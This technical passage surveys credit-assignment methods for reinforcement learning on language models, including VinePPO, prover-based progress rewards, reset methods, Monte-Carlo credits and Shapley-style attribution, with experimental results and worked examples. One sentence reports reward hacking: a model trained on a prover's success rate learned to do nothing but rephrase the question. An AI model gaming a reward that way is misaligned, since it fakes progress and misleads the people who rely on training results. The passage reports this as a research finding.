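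Kazemnejad and colleagues checked critics against values estimated from many continuations. The critics made systematic errors and ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. This may explain why GRPO can drop the critic without losing much.

VinePPO, which replaces the critic with sampled continuations, outperformed PPO, GRPO and several other methods in experiments that trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. It reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, including the time spent on continuations. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which matters when good problems are scarcer than computing power.

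### Progress measured with a separate prover

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue for deliberately using a different model, called the prover. They define a step's progress as how much it changes the prover's success rate. The update weights each step by the current model's value after the step plus a constant α times the step's progress.

If the prover is the current model itself, the two terms push in the same direction on average, and the update is equivalent to using outcome scores alone. A prover gives nearly every step zero credit if it is too strong, because it succeeds from almost any prefix, or too weak, because it fails from every prefix.

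The useful provers lie between these extremes. One such prover samples K solutions from a model and keeps the best. If the model succeeds with probability q, this best-of-K policy succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. With K = 4, a step that raises q from 5 to 10 percent raises the prover's success rate from 18.5 to 34.4 percent, so the step's credit is 0.158 instead of 0.05. A step that raises q from 50 to 60 percent gets a credit of 0.037 instead of 0.10. Using this prover therefore shifts credit toward progress where the model is weak.

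Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the model. The bound rises when the prover's credits vary more among the steps the model might take, and falls when those credits conflict with the model's own values. By this criterion, even a weak prover can be useful. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both a 2-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter one.

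The prover can affect the average update only because each step's weight leaves out the progress on later steps. Under the standard rule for turning credit into weight, a step's weight would include all progress from that step onward, which adds up to the final score minus the prover's value at the start of the step. That value depends only on the prefix, so subtracting it would not change the average update, which would be the same for every prover.

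Using the prover's success rate as the reward, instead of the change in that rate, can fail badly. A strong prover succeeds often both before and after the model restates the question, so every restatement earns a large reward. When Setlur and colleagues trained with such rewards, the model learned to do nothing but rephrase the question.

Rewarding progress raised test accuracy by more than 7 percent over training on a learned outcome reward, and reached a given accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. Using progress scores to guide a search for solutions was over 8 percent more accurate than ranking complete solutions by predicted outcome, and took 1.5 to 5 times less computation. The saving in training samples is not the same as a saving in total computation, because training a network to predict progress also requires many continuations from the prover.

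### Resetting to the first mistake

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) train on the continuations instead of discarding them. Their method returns to a point inside a failed solution and samples several new endings. It scores the endings, compares each score with the group's average as GRPO does, and trains only on the tokens after the reset point. The rest of the update comes from an ordinary GRPO group sampled from the prompt.

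Resetting to a prefix makes good use of outcome judgments, because they determine how two completions of the same prefix compare. Suppose the failed response is BC, the method resets to B, and continuing with D succeeds. If the model picks C and D equally often, D gets a weight of 1/2 and C a weight of −1/2, before dividing by the standard deviation. If the model already picks D 90 percent of the time, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. B gets no credit from this group in either case. The credits still depend on the current model, and the choice of reset point determines which tokens can receive any.

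Samanta and colleagues compare two ways of choosing that point. One picks a step at random, and the other has the model read its own failed solution and name the first wrong step. To explain why the choice should matter, they call a prefix improvable if some next step has an advantage above a threshold, and let p be the share of visited prefixes that are improvable. With a perfect test for improvable prefixes, the number of continuations needed is multiplied by p², and the guaranteed improvement, which covers only a single update, grows roughly as 1/p. If one prefix in ten is improvable, the algorithm needs a hundredth of the continuations, plus many queries to the test that each take little compute.

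A language model often misjudges where a response went wrong. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged responses to programming problems, about half of its reset points came at or before the real mistake. From those points, at least one of four new endings succeeded 28.7 percent of the time, compared with 16.3 percent when the prefix already contained the mistake.

Even so, choosing the reset point this way worked better than choosing it at random. With about eight responses per problem for every method, self-chosen resets gave the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks for a 14-billion-parameter model and on 6 of 10 for a 7-billion-parameter one. On programming problems, training with them was two to three times faster than with GRPO. Random resets performed about as well as GRPO.

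The gains were uneven, though. On olympiad problems like those used for training, the larger model scored 25.5 percent with self-chosen resets, 25.0 with GRPO and 26.0 without training. The largest improvements were on other subjects, such as physics, where self-chosen resets scored 45.5 percent and GRPO scored 26.9. But the physics scores varied widely across three runs with self-chosen resets, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

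### Counting the cost of continuations

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether such credits are worth the tokens they use, in 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Before each study, the team wrote down its hypotheses, the main comparisons and how small a difference would count as no difference. The plans were internal files, so the team's own records are the only evidence of when they were written. The runs being compared used the same random seeds, prompts and test samples.

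Their Monte-Carlo reward cuts each response at five fixed positions and has the current model write four continuations from each. It adds each segment's change in estimated success to the ordinary GRPO weight. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the text remaining after each one is 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of the response, which adds up to 2.5 responses. Four continuations per cut therefore add as many tokens as 10 extra responses, or 91 percent of all the tokens generated. Singh and colleagues measured the same share.

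On Qwen2.5-1.5B, training with the Monte-Carlo reward gave accuracy 1.5 percentage points higher than GRPO after the same number of updates. But 12.25 million generated tokens were enough for only 50 updates with the Monte-Carlo reward, compared with 584 with GRPO. When both methods used the same number of tokens, the Monte-Carlo reward finished 14.3 points behind (95 percent interval 12.7 to 16.0).

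Token counts somewhat overstate the time needed for continuations, because a graphics processor can generate many at once and doesn't have to train on them. The Monte-Carlo runs used up their tokens in 0.14 hours, while GRPO took 0.43. When Singh and colleagues stopped GRPO at the same training time, it still led by 7.8 points. The 14.3-point result came from a planned comparison, while the 1.5- and 7.8-point figures come from later, exploratory analysis of the same kind of runs.

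Fewer continuations per cut reduced the loss, as twelve new seeds showed:

| Continuations per cut | Updates within budget | Difference at equal updates | At equal tokens | At equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | +1.4 points | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

One continuation per cut did about as well per update as four because most of the noise came from sources other than sampling the continuations. With four per cut, that sampling contributed only 4 percent of the update's average squared size.

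Three Qwen3 models showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-1.5B, losing 8.0 to 10.0 points at equal tokens, though with only three seeds each. The team didn't test the Monte-Carlo reward on the two Llama models.

A comparison that stops at the Monte-Carlo reward's own training time could miss a late recovery. Another planned study therefore allowed responses of up to 768 tokens and gave every method as much time as GRPO needed to use its token budget. The Monte-Carlo reward finished 3.3 points behind GRPO with four continuations and 1.1 points behind with one, a difference that could be chance. A variant modeled on VinePPO also trailed by 1.1 points, and a variant that trained on its continuations trailed by 5.2.

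A learned critic came closest to being worth its extra training time. Singh and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the model's internal representations and subtracted its prediction from the final score. This gained 0.7 points at equal tokens but lost 0.7 points at equal training time, because fitting the critic took extra time.

The team also tried training on problems the model was predicted to solve about half the time, which takes less computation. With the same number of tokens, accuracy rose by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 1.7 points on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The other four models with the same pool of problems showed no significant gain. On the two models that improved, GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the method's accuracy.

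### Good direction, poor training

The Monte-Carlo credits did carry information about which tokens to reinforce. In experiments separate from the 1,668 runs, Singh and colleagues compared the update the credits produced with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. They first removed the part of each that an algorithm could get by reweighting whole responses. The cosine between the remainders averaged 0.84 over four batches, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. It was about zero for an implicit reward based on the log-ratio between the current model and the reference policy. It was also about zero when they shuffled the Monte-Carlo credits within each response, so the agreement depended on which tokens got the credit.

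The estimate of the right direction also came from continuations written by the current model. That suits a test of how to improve this model, but it means the high cosine is not evidence that the current model's credits describe each step's contribution better than a prover's do.

The good direction did not lead to better training either. When the team added the credits with a small weight, accuracy was within 3 points of GRPO's after the same number of updates. With a large weight, it finished 12.4 points lower. In runs the team followed closely, the cosine stayed above 0.96 while accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent. The model's outputs also became more random and moved much further from the original model's, which is consistent with following a signal beyond the small changes for which it is accurate.

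A second gradient test accounted for noise and compute. By this test, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The test correctly predicted that one continuation per cut would beat two, and two would beat four. But when Singh and colleagues used it to predict accuracy, its predictions were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five rewards they checked, enough to make a useless method look useful.

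### Larger models and longer answers

These results conflict with VinePPO's, and the two studies differ in many ways. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled nine continuations at every reasoning step, used models already fine-tuned on the task, took several update steps on each batch and penalized departures from the reference policy. Singh and colleagues call their version an adaptation and say a faithful reproduction might do better. They also tested a separate prover, which gained 2.3 points over GRPO in eight pairs of runs, with an interval from −0.7 to 5.2. This result is too uncertain to support or contradict Setlur and colleagues' much larger gains.

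The short response limit probably exaggerated the largest loss. The limit of 380 tokens cut off 73 percent of the model's initial responses, so part of the training consisted of learning to be brief. GRPO had over ten times as many updates to learn this. By the end of the token budget, 22 percent of its responses still hit the limit, compared with 67 percent for the Monte-Carlo reward with four continuations. With a limit of 768 tokens, the loss at an equal token budget was 6.6 points instead of 14.3.

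Larger models have had less testing. In the separate experiments, which included 43 runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the Monte-Carlo credits did not beat GRPO on average at any weight tested, even ignoring the compute they require, but each setting had at most five seeds. The matched-compute runs used models with at most 4 billion parameters, and all used mathematics problems with numerical answers.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns long reasoning. Equal weighting becomes noisier as responses grow, so finer credit can help more there, but continuations also take more tokens. If a 23,000-token response is cut every 128 tokens, with four continuations from each cut running to the end, valuing that one response takes about 8 million tokens, or two-thirds of the token budget for an entire training run on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Cutting it into only six segments would reduce this to 230,000 tokens, but each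 credit would then cover nearly 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

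## What do Shapley and attribution methods assume about order and baseline?

A developer can also assign credit to parts of a finished response by changing them and scoring the altered text. This needs no new continuations, because the rest of the response stays the same. But something has to replace each missing part, and when several parts change, they have to change in some order.

### Replacing the tokens of BD

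Suppose the baseline response is AC, so A stands in for B and C stands in for D. Replacing both tokens turns AC into BD. If the first token changes first, AC becomes BC, which scores 0, and then BD, which scores 1, so D gets all the credit. If the second token changes first, AC becomes AD, which also scores 0, and then BD, so B gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each token 1/2.

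With AD as the baseline, D is already in place, so B gets all the credit in either order. With BC as the baseline, D gets all of it.

| Baseline response | Left to right: B, D | Right to left: B, D | Shapley average: B, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| AD | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| BC | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Average over all four responses | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4 | 3/8, 3/8 |

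Averaging over orders removes the need to choose an order, but we still have to choose a baseline, and in this example changing the baseline can move all the credit from one token to the other.

The last row uses each of the four responses as the baseline in turn and averages the results. In left-to-right order, B gets 1/4 and D gets 1/2, the same as their advantages under a model that picks among tokens with equal probability. Credit based on prefix values is therefore also a replacement method, one that always works from left to right and fills in the missing text with the model's own continuations.

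Some methods avoid the question of order by removing or replacing one part of the complete response at a time. Replacing B with A lowers BD's score by 1, as does replacing D with C, so the two effects add up to 2 although the score is 1. If either B or D alone had been enough for a score of 1, both effects would have been 0. These methods need a further step to make the effects add up to the outcome score.

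### Blanks in place of phrases

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to responses scored by a reward model. It cuts a response into tokens, phrases or sentences. To value a subset of these pieces, it keeps them in their original positions, fills the other positions with blank spaces, and runs the reward model on the result. It sets the value of a completely blank response to zero, so the pieces' shares add up to the full score. Each piece's share goes to its last token.

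Attention-based credit (ABC), an earlier method, divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each token. Cao and colleagues object that attention weights don't reliably measure contribution and can never be negative. In their example, a film review says that some scenes are disturbing to sit through but the story is moving. SCAR gives "moving" a credit of 4.0, "disturbing" −0.5 and "sit" −1.8.

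The sign of a credit can depend on the zero point, though. Suppose all the reward model's scores rose by 6. The predicted preferences would stay the same, because 6 would be a prompt constant. But SCAR would still set the blank response's value to zero, so each credit in a six-piece response would rise by 1, and a phrase's credit of −0.5 would become 0.5.

The method also assumes that the reward model's scores for text with gaps are meaningful, although reward models learn from complete responses. Blanking out "not" in "This drug is not safe for children" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while blanking out "safe" leaves a broken one. The score may fall in both cases, but only the first fall reflects a false claim, since the Second comes from the text looking odd. Cao and colleagues write that, ideally, the model being trained would fill the gaps many times and the method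 would average the scores. They use blanks as a practical approximation and list the reliance on scores for partial text as a limitation.

They also note that the method may not suit a program that checks only the final answer. Blanking out the reasoning would not change the program's output, so the piece containing the answer would get all the credit. The Shapley value would then give almost the same result as terminal credit.

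With PPO, SCAR achieved higher average reward than terminal credit on all three tasks. The average rose from 6.86 to 9.27 for film reviews by GPT-2 small, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries by Pythia-1B, and from 6.93 to 7.31 for instruction following by OpenLLaMA-7B. AI judges preferred SCAR's summaries 61.2 percent of the time and its answers to instructions 56.3 percent. Spreading the score evenly over all tokens also raised the film-review average, to 7.73, so part of SCAR's gain there may come from giving rewards earlier. But on instruction following, the even split averaged 6.17, which was worse than terminal credit.

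### Scoring text as it accumulates

RED avoids gaps by crediting each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. This takes little extra compute because the reward model already computes an internal representation at every token. But a sentence may score low only because it is unfinished, in which case the tokens that complete it get credit for finishing it.

RED's fixed order also affects credit. In the Mickey Mouse example, "Yes" gets 0.40 of the total score of 0.80, largely because it comes first. The rest of the response states that Disney was the creator, so removing only "Yes" from the complete response would probably change the score very little.

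*Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, a version of the RED paper submitted to a journal, tests the method on question answering. With LLaMA-7B, the average reward rose from 1.455 for ordinary PPO to 3.475 for PPO with RED. GPT-4 preferred the RED model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.5 percent for ordinary PPO. LLaMA3-8B also got a higher reward with RED, 5.625 against 3.965, but had little advantage in GPT-4's comparisons, because wins rose from 38.0 to 44.5 percent and losses rose almost as much, from 25.5 to 31.5 percent. The paper also argues that a redistribution need not be optimal to help learning, so its case for RED doesn't depend on 0.40 being the right credit for "Yes".

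In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) use the language model itself to score unfinished reasoning. After each segment, they calculate the probability the model assigns to a reference answer and to a reference solution, both usually taken from the training data. The segment's credit is the change in the sum of the two probabilities. This avoids generating continuations, which they consider too slow for long reasoning. To choose the segments, they cut the text at markers such as line breaks, then merge the neighboring segments in which the model was least uncertain. The remaining cuts tend to fall where the reasoning could have gone another way.

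The reference solution acts as a continuation policy that always solves the problem the same way. If a problem has two very different proofs, progress on the one that isn't in the data can look like no progress. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could then be "nonsensical", but they assume such cases are rare, partly because mathematics problems usually have a single answer, although many solutions can lead to the same answer.

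Their normalization can also violate the requirement that the shares add up to 1, which they say is needed to preserve the outcome score. In the main experiment, they divide each change by the sum of the absolute values, so changes of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 become shares of 0.5, 0.33 and −0.17, which add up to only 0.67. In a smaller experiment, they use a formula that makes every share positive and the total 1.

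In the main experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, RREDCoT scored higher than GRPO for 2024 (90.8 percent against 85.0) and 2026 (47.5 against 44.2), but lower for 2025 (58.3 against 60.0). It gained about 2 points on two other benchmarks. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and RREDCoT used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute. GRPO also seems to have scored complete responses with a checker, and RREDCoT with the probability of the reference answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the credits.

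### Putting the steps in a different order

SCAR varies which pieces are present but leaves each one in its place. In *SSVPO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead build alternative chains of reasoning by inserting the steps in different orders, and measure how much each step contributes to them. They argue that this assigns credit more fairly to the individual steps of a partly correct solution. Steps with zero credit can be dropped to shorten the reasoning.

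Across seven benchmarks, SSVPO outperformed GRPO, VinePPO and several other methods. It raised accuracy by up to 11.6 percent and cut the number of tokens by up to 18.1 percent.

Two independent calculations in a solution can come in either order. But if a solution defines a quantity, calculates it, and then uses the result, only one of the six possible orders puts every step after the steps it depends on. If all six counted equally, five-sixths of a step's credit would come from chains that make little sense.

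### Masking one piece at a time

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) introduced OAR in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. The method replaces one token of the reasoning with a meaningless padding token, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer shift. A version that needs less computation adds a little random noise to the tokens' numerical representations and uses a gradient to estimate every token's influence at once.

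The natural measure of a token's effect would be the change in the actual reward, but a checker usually returns only pass or fail, and testing every token would take too much compute. The substitute is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities with and without the token masked. If this divergence is I, the probability of a correct answer changes by at most √(I/2), so a divergence of 0.02 means a change of at most 10 percentage points. A large divergence doesn't guarantee a large change, because probability may only have moved from one wrong answer to another.

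OAR reduces the weight of the least influential tokens and increases the weight of the others. It then rescales the weights to average 1, so the overall size of the update stays close to GRPO's. Because the divergence has no sign, OAR doesn't distinguish helpful tokens from harmful ones. If a correct response contains an influential mistake that the model recovered from, the update reinforces the mistake more strongly than GRPO would.

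*Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) masks whole calculations or sentences and measures the drop in the probability of the model's answer, keeping the sign of the change. Of 13,737 masked passages, 3.5 percent were distractions, meaning the answer became more probable without them. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the most important passages as among the least important, while definitions such as "let x denote" were more common among the least important.

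Masking holds all the later text fixed, so it misses a step's influence on what the model writes next, as the result for definitions shows. Once a later calculation has used a definition, the model no longer has to read the definition to find the answer, so masking it changes little. But without the definition, the model might never have written the calculation, and sampling continuations includes that influence.

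*S2T-RLHF*, mentioned earlier, makes the smallest changes to the text. It deletes one word from a sentence, trying up to three words in turn, and records how the reward model's score and the sentence's internal representation change. From these changes, a regression estimates an influence vector v for each sentence, the direction in which a change of meaning would raise the score most. The method then finds positive numbers β that satisfy

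β_i × (v_i · Σ_j β_j v_j) = 1

for every sentence i. The expression in brackets, divided by its sum over all sentences, is the sentence's share of the score.

This rule comes from Nash bargaining, a theory of how parties divide a joint gain. The paper adopts it because the shares are smooth and symmetric, and says that other rules with similar properties could replace it. If the influence vectors are at right angles, each share is proportional to its vector's length, so lengths of 3 and 1 give shares of 3/4 and 1/4. Length does not depend on sign, so a sentence whose words lower the score can get as large a share as one whose words raise it.

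The table compares five methods that leave the steps in their original order.

| Method | Unit | What happens to the missing text | What measures the effect | Do the credits add up to the outcome score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | Token, phrase or sentence | Blank spaces replace it | Reward model | Yes |
| RED | Token | The text stops early | Reward model | Yes, up to a prompt constant |
| RREDCoT | Segment of reasoning | A reference answer and solution replace it | Their probability under the model | Only if no share is negative |
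| OAR | Token | A padding token or noise replaces it | Shift in the model's answer probabilities | No, but the weights average 1 |
| S2T-RLHF | Sentence, then token | One word disappears | Reward model | Yes |

### How grouping changes a token's share

Suppose a response has six tokens, five for a calculation and one for the answer, and a checker accepts it only if all six are present. If each token is a unit, each gets a Shapley value of 1/6, so the calculation gets 5/6. If the whole calculation is one unit and the answer is another, each gets 1/2. Splitting the calculation's half evenly among its tokens gives each 1/10, while the answer's share has tripled. If the model writes the calculation as two sentences, and each sentence is a unit alongside the answer, the calculation gets 2/3 and the answer 1/3.

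Grouping also affects how SCAR saves computation. An exact Shapley value requires a score for every subset of pieces, which is impractical for long responses. SCAR therefore uses the Owen value, which includes or excludes each of the other groups as a whole, so the number of scores grows only with the square of the number of pieces. Cao and colleagues describe this as an approximation, but the Owen and Shapley values can differ even when both are computed exactly. In the six-token example, the Shapley value is 1/6 for each token. With the calculation as a group, the Owen value is 1/10 for each of its tokens and 1/2 for the answer. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization (OSPO)* (Nath, Garakani and colleagues, 2026) also uses Owen values, to credit segments of text in personalized recommendations.

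Researchers have practical reasons for choosing units larger than single tokens. Khandoga and colleagues point out that masking every token in a solution takes 200 to 500 runs of the model, while masking longer passages takes 5 to 10. They add that "23", "+" and "45" are not reasoning steps by themselves.

*S2T-RLHF* argues against very fine credit in general. People judge sentences or larger units, such as whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. Dividing a noisy score among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. In a single illustrative run with a high learning rate, the training reward under SCAR and ABC fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while S2T-RLHF remained fairly stable. This shows that fine credit can be unstable, but not how often.

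### Fair shares as a training signal

The Shapley axioms describe a fair way to divide the proceeds of finished work, whereas training is meant to change what the model does next.

Suppose a model picks B 99 percent of the time, but picks D after B only 1 percent of the time. With AC as the baseline, the Shapley value still gives B and D a credit of 1/2 each. Symmetry requires this because the two tokens have the same effect on the score, however often the model already picks them. But the advantages are about 0.0001 for B and 0.99 for D, because the model has almost nothing left to learn about picking B. PPO's critic can partly correct the Shapley credits by subtracting the credit it expects.

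The rule that a part with no effect gets no credit can also mislead. If a model checks its arithmetic and finds no mistake, the check doesn't change the answer. A method that gives the check zero credit, or removes it to save tokens, may discourage checking that would catch mistakes in other problems.

Other axioms suit training better. One requires the credits to add up to the outcome score, so they fit the judgment. Another, additivity, lets a developer who adds a helpfulness score to a safety score work out the credits for each separately and then add them. But the axioms apply only after the developer has chosen the pieces, the baseline and the scoring method. They also allow hindsight credit, which can bias the average update. For example, with AC as the baseline, B gets 1/2 in BD and 0 in BC, so its credit depends on the step that follows it.

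When an agent uses outside tools, some of the result may be due to luck. Li, Lee and Bareinboim argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that existing methods often fail to separate luck from the agent's skill, and they propose a Shapley value based on causal models to separate the two. A developer who uses their method has to decide how to treat chance as well as how to divide the text.

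### What a gain in accuracy shows

On Qwen2.5-7B, OAR raised the average score over five mathematics benchmarks from 51.3 for GRPO to 53.7, and the faster version reached 53.2. Random weights gave 51.1, so uneven weights alone don't explain the gain. The full version took 4.2 times as much training time per token as GRPO, and the faster one took 1.4 times as much.

Khandoga and colleagues added a stricter control by reversing their weights, so that the least important passages got the most weight. On grade-school math problems, their normal weights improved accuracy over equal weights by 0.8 to 1.1 points on three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, while the reversed weights reduced it by 0.3 to 1.8 points. With three random seeds per model, the improvement in final accuracy was statistically significant for only one model. The consistent pattern is still decent evidence that masking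 finds passages worth emphasizing in training. It doesn't show that one passage contributed twice as much as another, because many other weights with a similar ranking could have produced the same gain.

Accuracy can also depend heavily on how a method turns its scores into weights. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.8 with GRPO. Li and colleagues tried the version of OAR that needs less compute with four settings of the threshold that separates tokens to suppress from tokens to boost. It scored 78.1, 74.2, 70.1 and 61.3, the last in a run that became unstable. All four runs measured influence in the same way, so the accuracy of any one of them could mislead a reader about whether OAR had found the important tokens.

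Giving every sentence an equal share of the credit can achieve most of the gain of a method that works out which sentences mattered. On Gemma-2-9B, answers from a model trained with S2T-RLHF, which sets each sentence's share by bargaining, beat those from ordinary RLHF 53.3 percent of the time and lost 38.3 percent of the time. With equal shares, the figures were 51.4 and 38.8 percent, so the lead fell only from 15 points to 12.6.

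Methods that emphasize very different tokens can all improve on GRPO. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) told a model that its solution was right, then that it was wrong, and measured how each message changed the probability of every token already in the solution. Among tokens that both messages clearly affected, 91 to 96 percent moved in the same direction. The most sensitive tokens included words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", while numbers and mathematical symbols changed little. He and colleagues gave the sensitive tokens less weight and outperformed GRPO with the same number of updates. This doesn't conflict with OAR's results, because OAR measures a token's effect on the answer instead of its sensitivity to feedback. But the two results show that a method can succeed by giving unhelpful tokens less weight, without measuring what any token contributed.

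Li and colleagues checked credits directly, without relying on accuracy after training. They replaced single tokens in correct solutions with the model's second choice and had the model rewrite the rest. They called a token causal if the new answer was wrong. In 500 solutions, OAR's top-ranked tokens included more causal tokens than those ranked highest by the model's uncertainty. This test also assumes a baseline (the model's second choice) and a continuation policy (the model's most probable text).

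Ielanskyi and colleagues compared several kinds of credit with estimates from sampled continuations. RREDCoT's credits correlated fairly well with the estimates, especially late in the response, but the effects of removing one part at a time correlated mainly with gradient-based scores. The researchers concluded that these effects would be redundant as training weights because gradient descent already accounts for them. The small gains from OAR and from masking passages are some evidence against this conclusion.

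The correlation with sampled continuations is evidence that RREDCoT estimates, with little compute, how each segment changes the prefix value under the current model. For BD, a perfect estimate of this kind would give 1/4 to B and 1/2 to D if the model picked every token evenly. SCAR's formula with AC as the baseline would give 1/2 to each. A test against sampled continuations would count this split as an error only because the test uses prefix value as its standard.

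## When does the choice of credit change what the model learns?

With unlimited training, any two prefix credits that fit the same outcome judgments should lead to the same model. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, and in a token tree, all credits that fit the same judgments differ only by such shaping. Skalse and colleagues proved the same for policies that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, an objective close to RLHF's, which penalizes departures from the reference policy. Their Theorem 3.3 also implies that in a token tree, any change to the credits other than potential shaping changes the resulting policy.

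### Why the division often makes no difference

Those theorems describe the end of training. A result in He and colleagues' paper on response-level rewards covers each update along the way. Suppose a response has T tokens, with credits c_1 to c_T that add up to the score R, and let g_t be the gradient of token t's log-probability. Under the standard rule for turning credit into weight,

weight of token t = c_t + … + c_T = R − (c_1 + … + c_{t−1})

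average of (c_1 + … + c_{t−1}) × g_t = 0

The second line holds because the earlier credits do not depend on which token the model picks at step t, so the terms containing them average to zero. The average update is therefore the same as if every token had a weight of R.

In the small tree, terminal credit gives D a weight of 1 and C a weight of 0 after B, while early credit gives D a weight of 0 and C a weight of −1. Training with terminal credit raises the probability of D when the model picks it, and training with early credit lowers the probability of C when the model picks it. On average, both shift the same amount of probability from C to D.

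He et al. assume that true token rewards exist but are unknown, and prove that the response's score is enough to give the right average update. They conclude that developers can treat the training algorithm as a black box and work on improving the score. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same equal weights but calls them a credit assignment failure. The two papers are compatible because the proof concerns the average over many responses, while the failure occurs within a single response.

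An exact critic would remove even the differences within a single response. PPO builds a token's weight from terms of the form "credit plus the value after the token minus the value before it". Shaping adds Φ(ha) − Φ(h) to the credit and lowers the credit still to come from each prefix h by Φ(h). The exact critic's values fall by the same amounts, so the changes cancel in every term.

The argument for the average update depends on several conditions:

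- Each token's weight includes all the credit that comes after it.
- No token's credit depends on later text.
- Later credit counts in full, and the algorithm does not cut off or rescale the credits.
- There are enough samples to average out the noise.
- The developer uses the credits only for training, not to compare unfinished responses.

### Credits used directly as gradient weights

Many methods multiply each token's gradient by that token's own credit and ignore the credit of later tokens. Suppose a developer adds 1 to the credit of the first token in a two-token response and subtracts 1 from the credit of the second. If the credits are rewards, each token's weight is the sum of its own credit and any later credit, so the first token's weight changes by 1 − 1 = 0. The second token's weight falls by 1 whichever token it is, so the effect cancels on average. If the credits are used directly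 as weights, the change pushes the first token's probability up and the second's down. When only responses beginning with token B get these extra credits, the model learns to pick B more often, whatever the scores are.

The table applies both rules to the small tree, for a model that picks every token with equal probability. Each number is the average weight of B minus the average weight of A, so a positive number means training makes B more likely.

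| Credit | Weights include later credit | Credits used as weights |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Early | 0.5 | 1 |
| Arbitrary (5 for A, −2 for B) | 0.5 | −7 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Advantage | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The push toward D over C after B is 1 in every row under either rule, because the judgments determine that difference.

With terminal credit as weights, the model learns to follow B with D but never learns to start with B. With the arbitrary credit, it learns to start with A, from which no response can succeed. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition under which process rewards avoid both failures, which is that the actions with the highest cumulative process reward are always among the best for the outcome. A tie that includes a worse action, as in the first row, violates this condition.

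PPO meets the condition when it treats the credits from RED or DPO as rewards. VinePPO leaves out later credit, but it still gets the right average because its credits are the current model's advantages. *PGPO* (2026), a method for agents that act over many turns, estimates a potential for each state from a group of attempts and uses the change in potential as an advantage. The shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that this use is safe, because it covers rewards rather than weights. PGPO's weights would be right on average if its potentials matched the current model's prefix values.

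*DRACO* (2026) keeps GRPO's scores and group normalization but gives each step of an agent's attempt its own weight. Other methods multiply the response's weight by a different factor for each token. One of these, *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, gives less weight to tokens sensitive to feedback and rescales the factors to preserve a "credit budget".

A method can preserve that budget and still change the average update. Suppose a solution will succeed 90 percent of the time whichever of two words comes next, and the group's average success rate is 50 percent. Under equal weighting, both words have an average weight of 0.4, before dividing by the standard deviation, and their effects on the model's preference cancel. If a method doubles the factor for one of the words, that word's average weight becomes 0.8, and the model learns to prefer it even though it doesn't change the chance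 of success.

A factor that depends only on the text before the token, such as the model's uncertainty at that point, would change only how fast the model learns there. Rescaling the factors over the whole response makes each depend on later text too.

### Credit that depends on later text

Hindsight credit can bias the update even if the algorithm counts all later credit. Under the standard rule, the average weight of a token a after a prefix h is

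(average final score after a) − (average credit that earlier tokens end up with after a)

With prefix credit, the subtracted amount is the same for every possible token a, so it cancels. With hindsight credit, the choice of a can change the credit given to earlier tokens, and the update then leaves out part of the effect of that choice.

For example, if the two tokens of each response split the score equally, D's weight after B is 1/2 and C's is 0, so the push toward D is half as strong as it should be. If 500 tokens share a score equally, the last one's weight is 1/500 of the score. Hindsight credit can reverse the push. If B gets 2 and D gets −1 in BD, and both tokens of BC get 0, the credits in each response still add up to its score, but the model learns to prefer C to D after B.

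A developer can remove the bias by adding the earlier credit back in. But then every token's weight is the whole score, and the division no longer has any effect.

RED, DPO's log-ratios, and rewards based on prefix value avoid this bias, but SCAR, attention-based credit, and other methods that use the whole response to divide the score generally do not.

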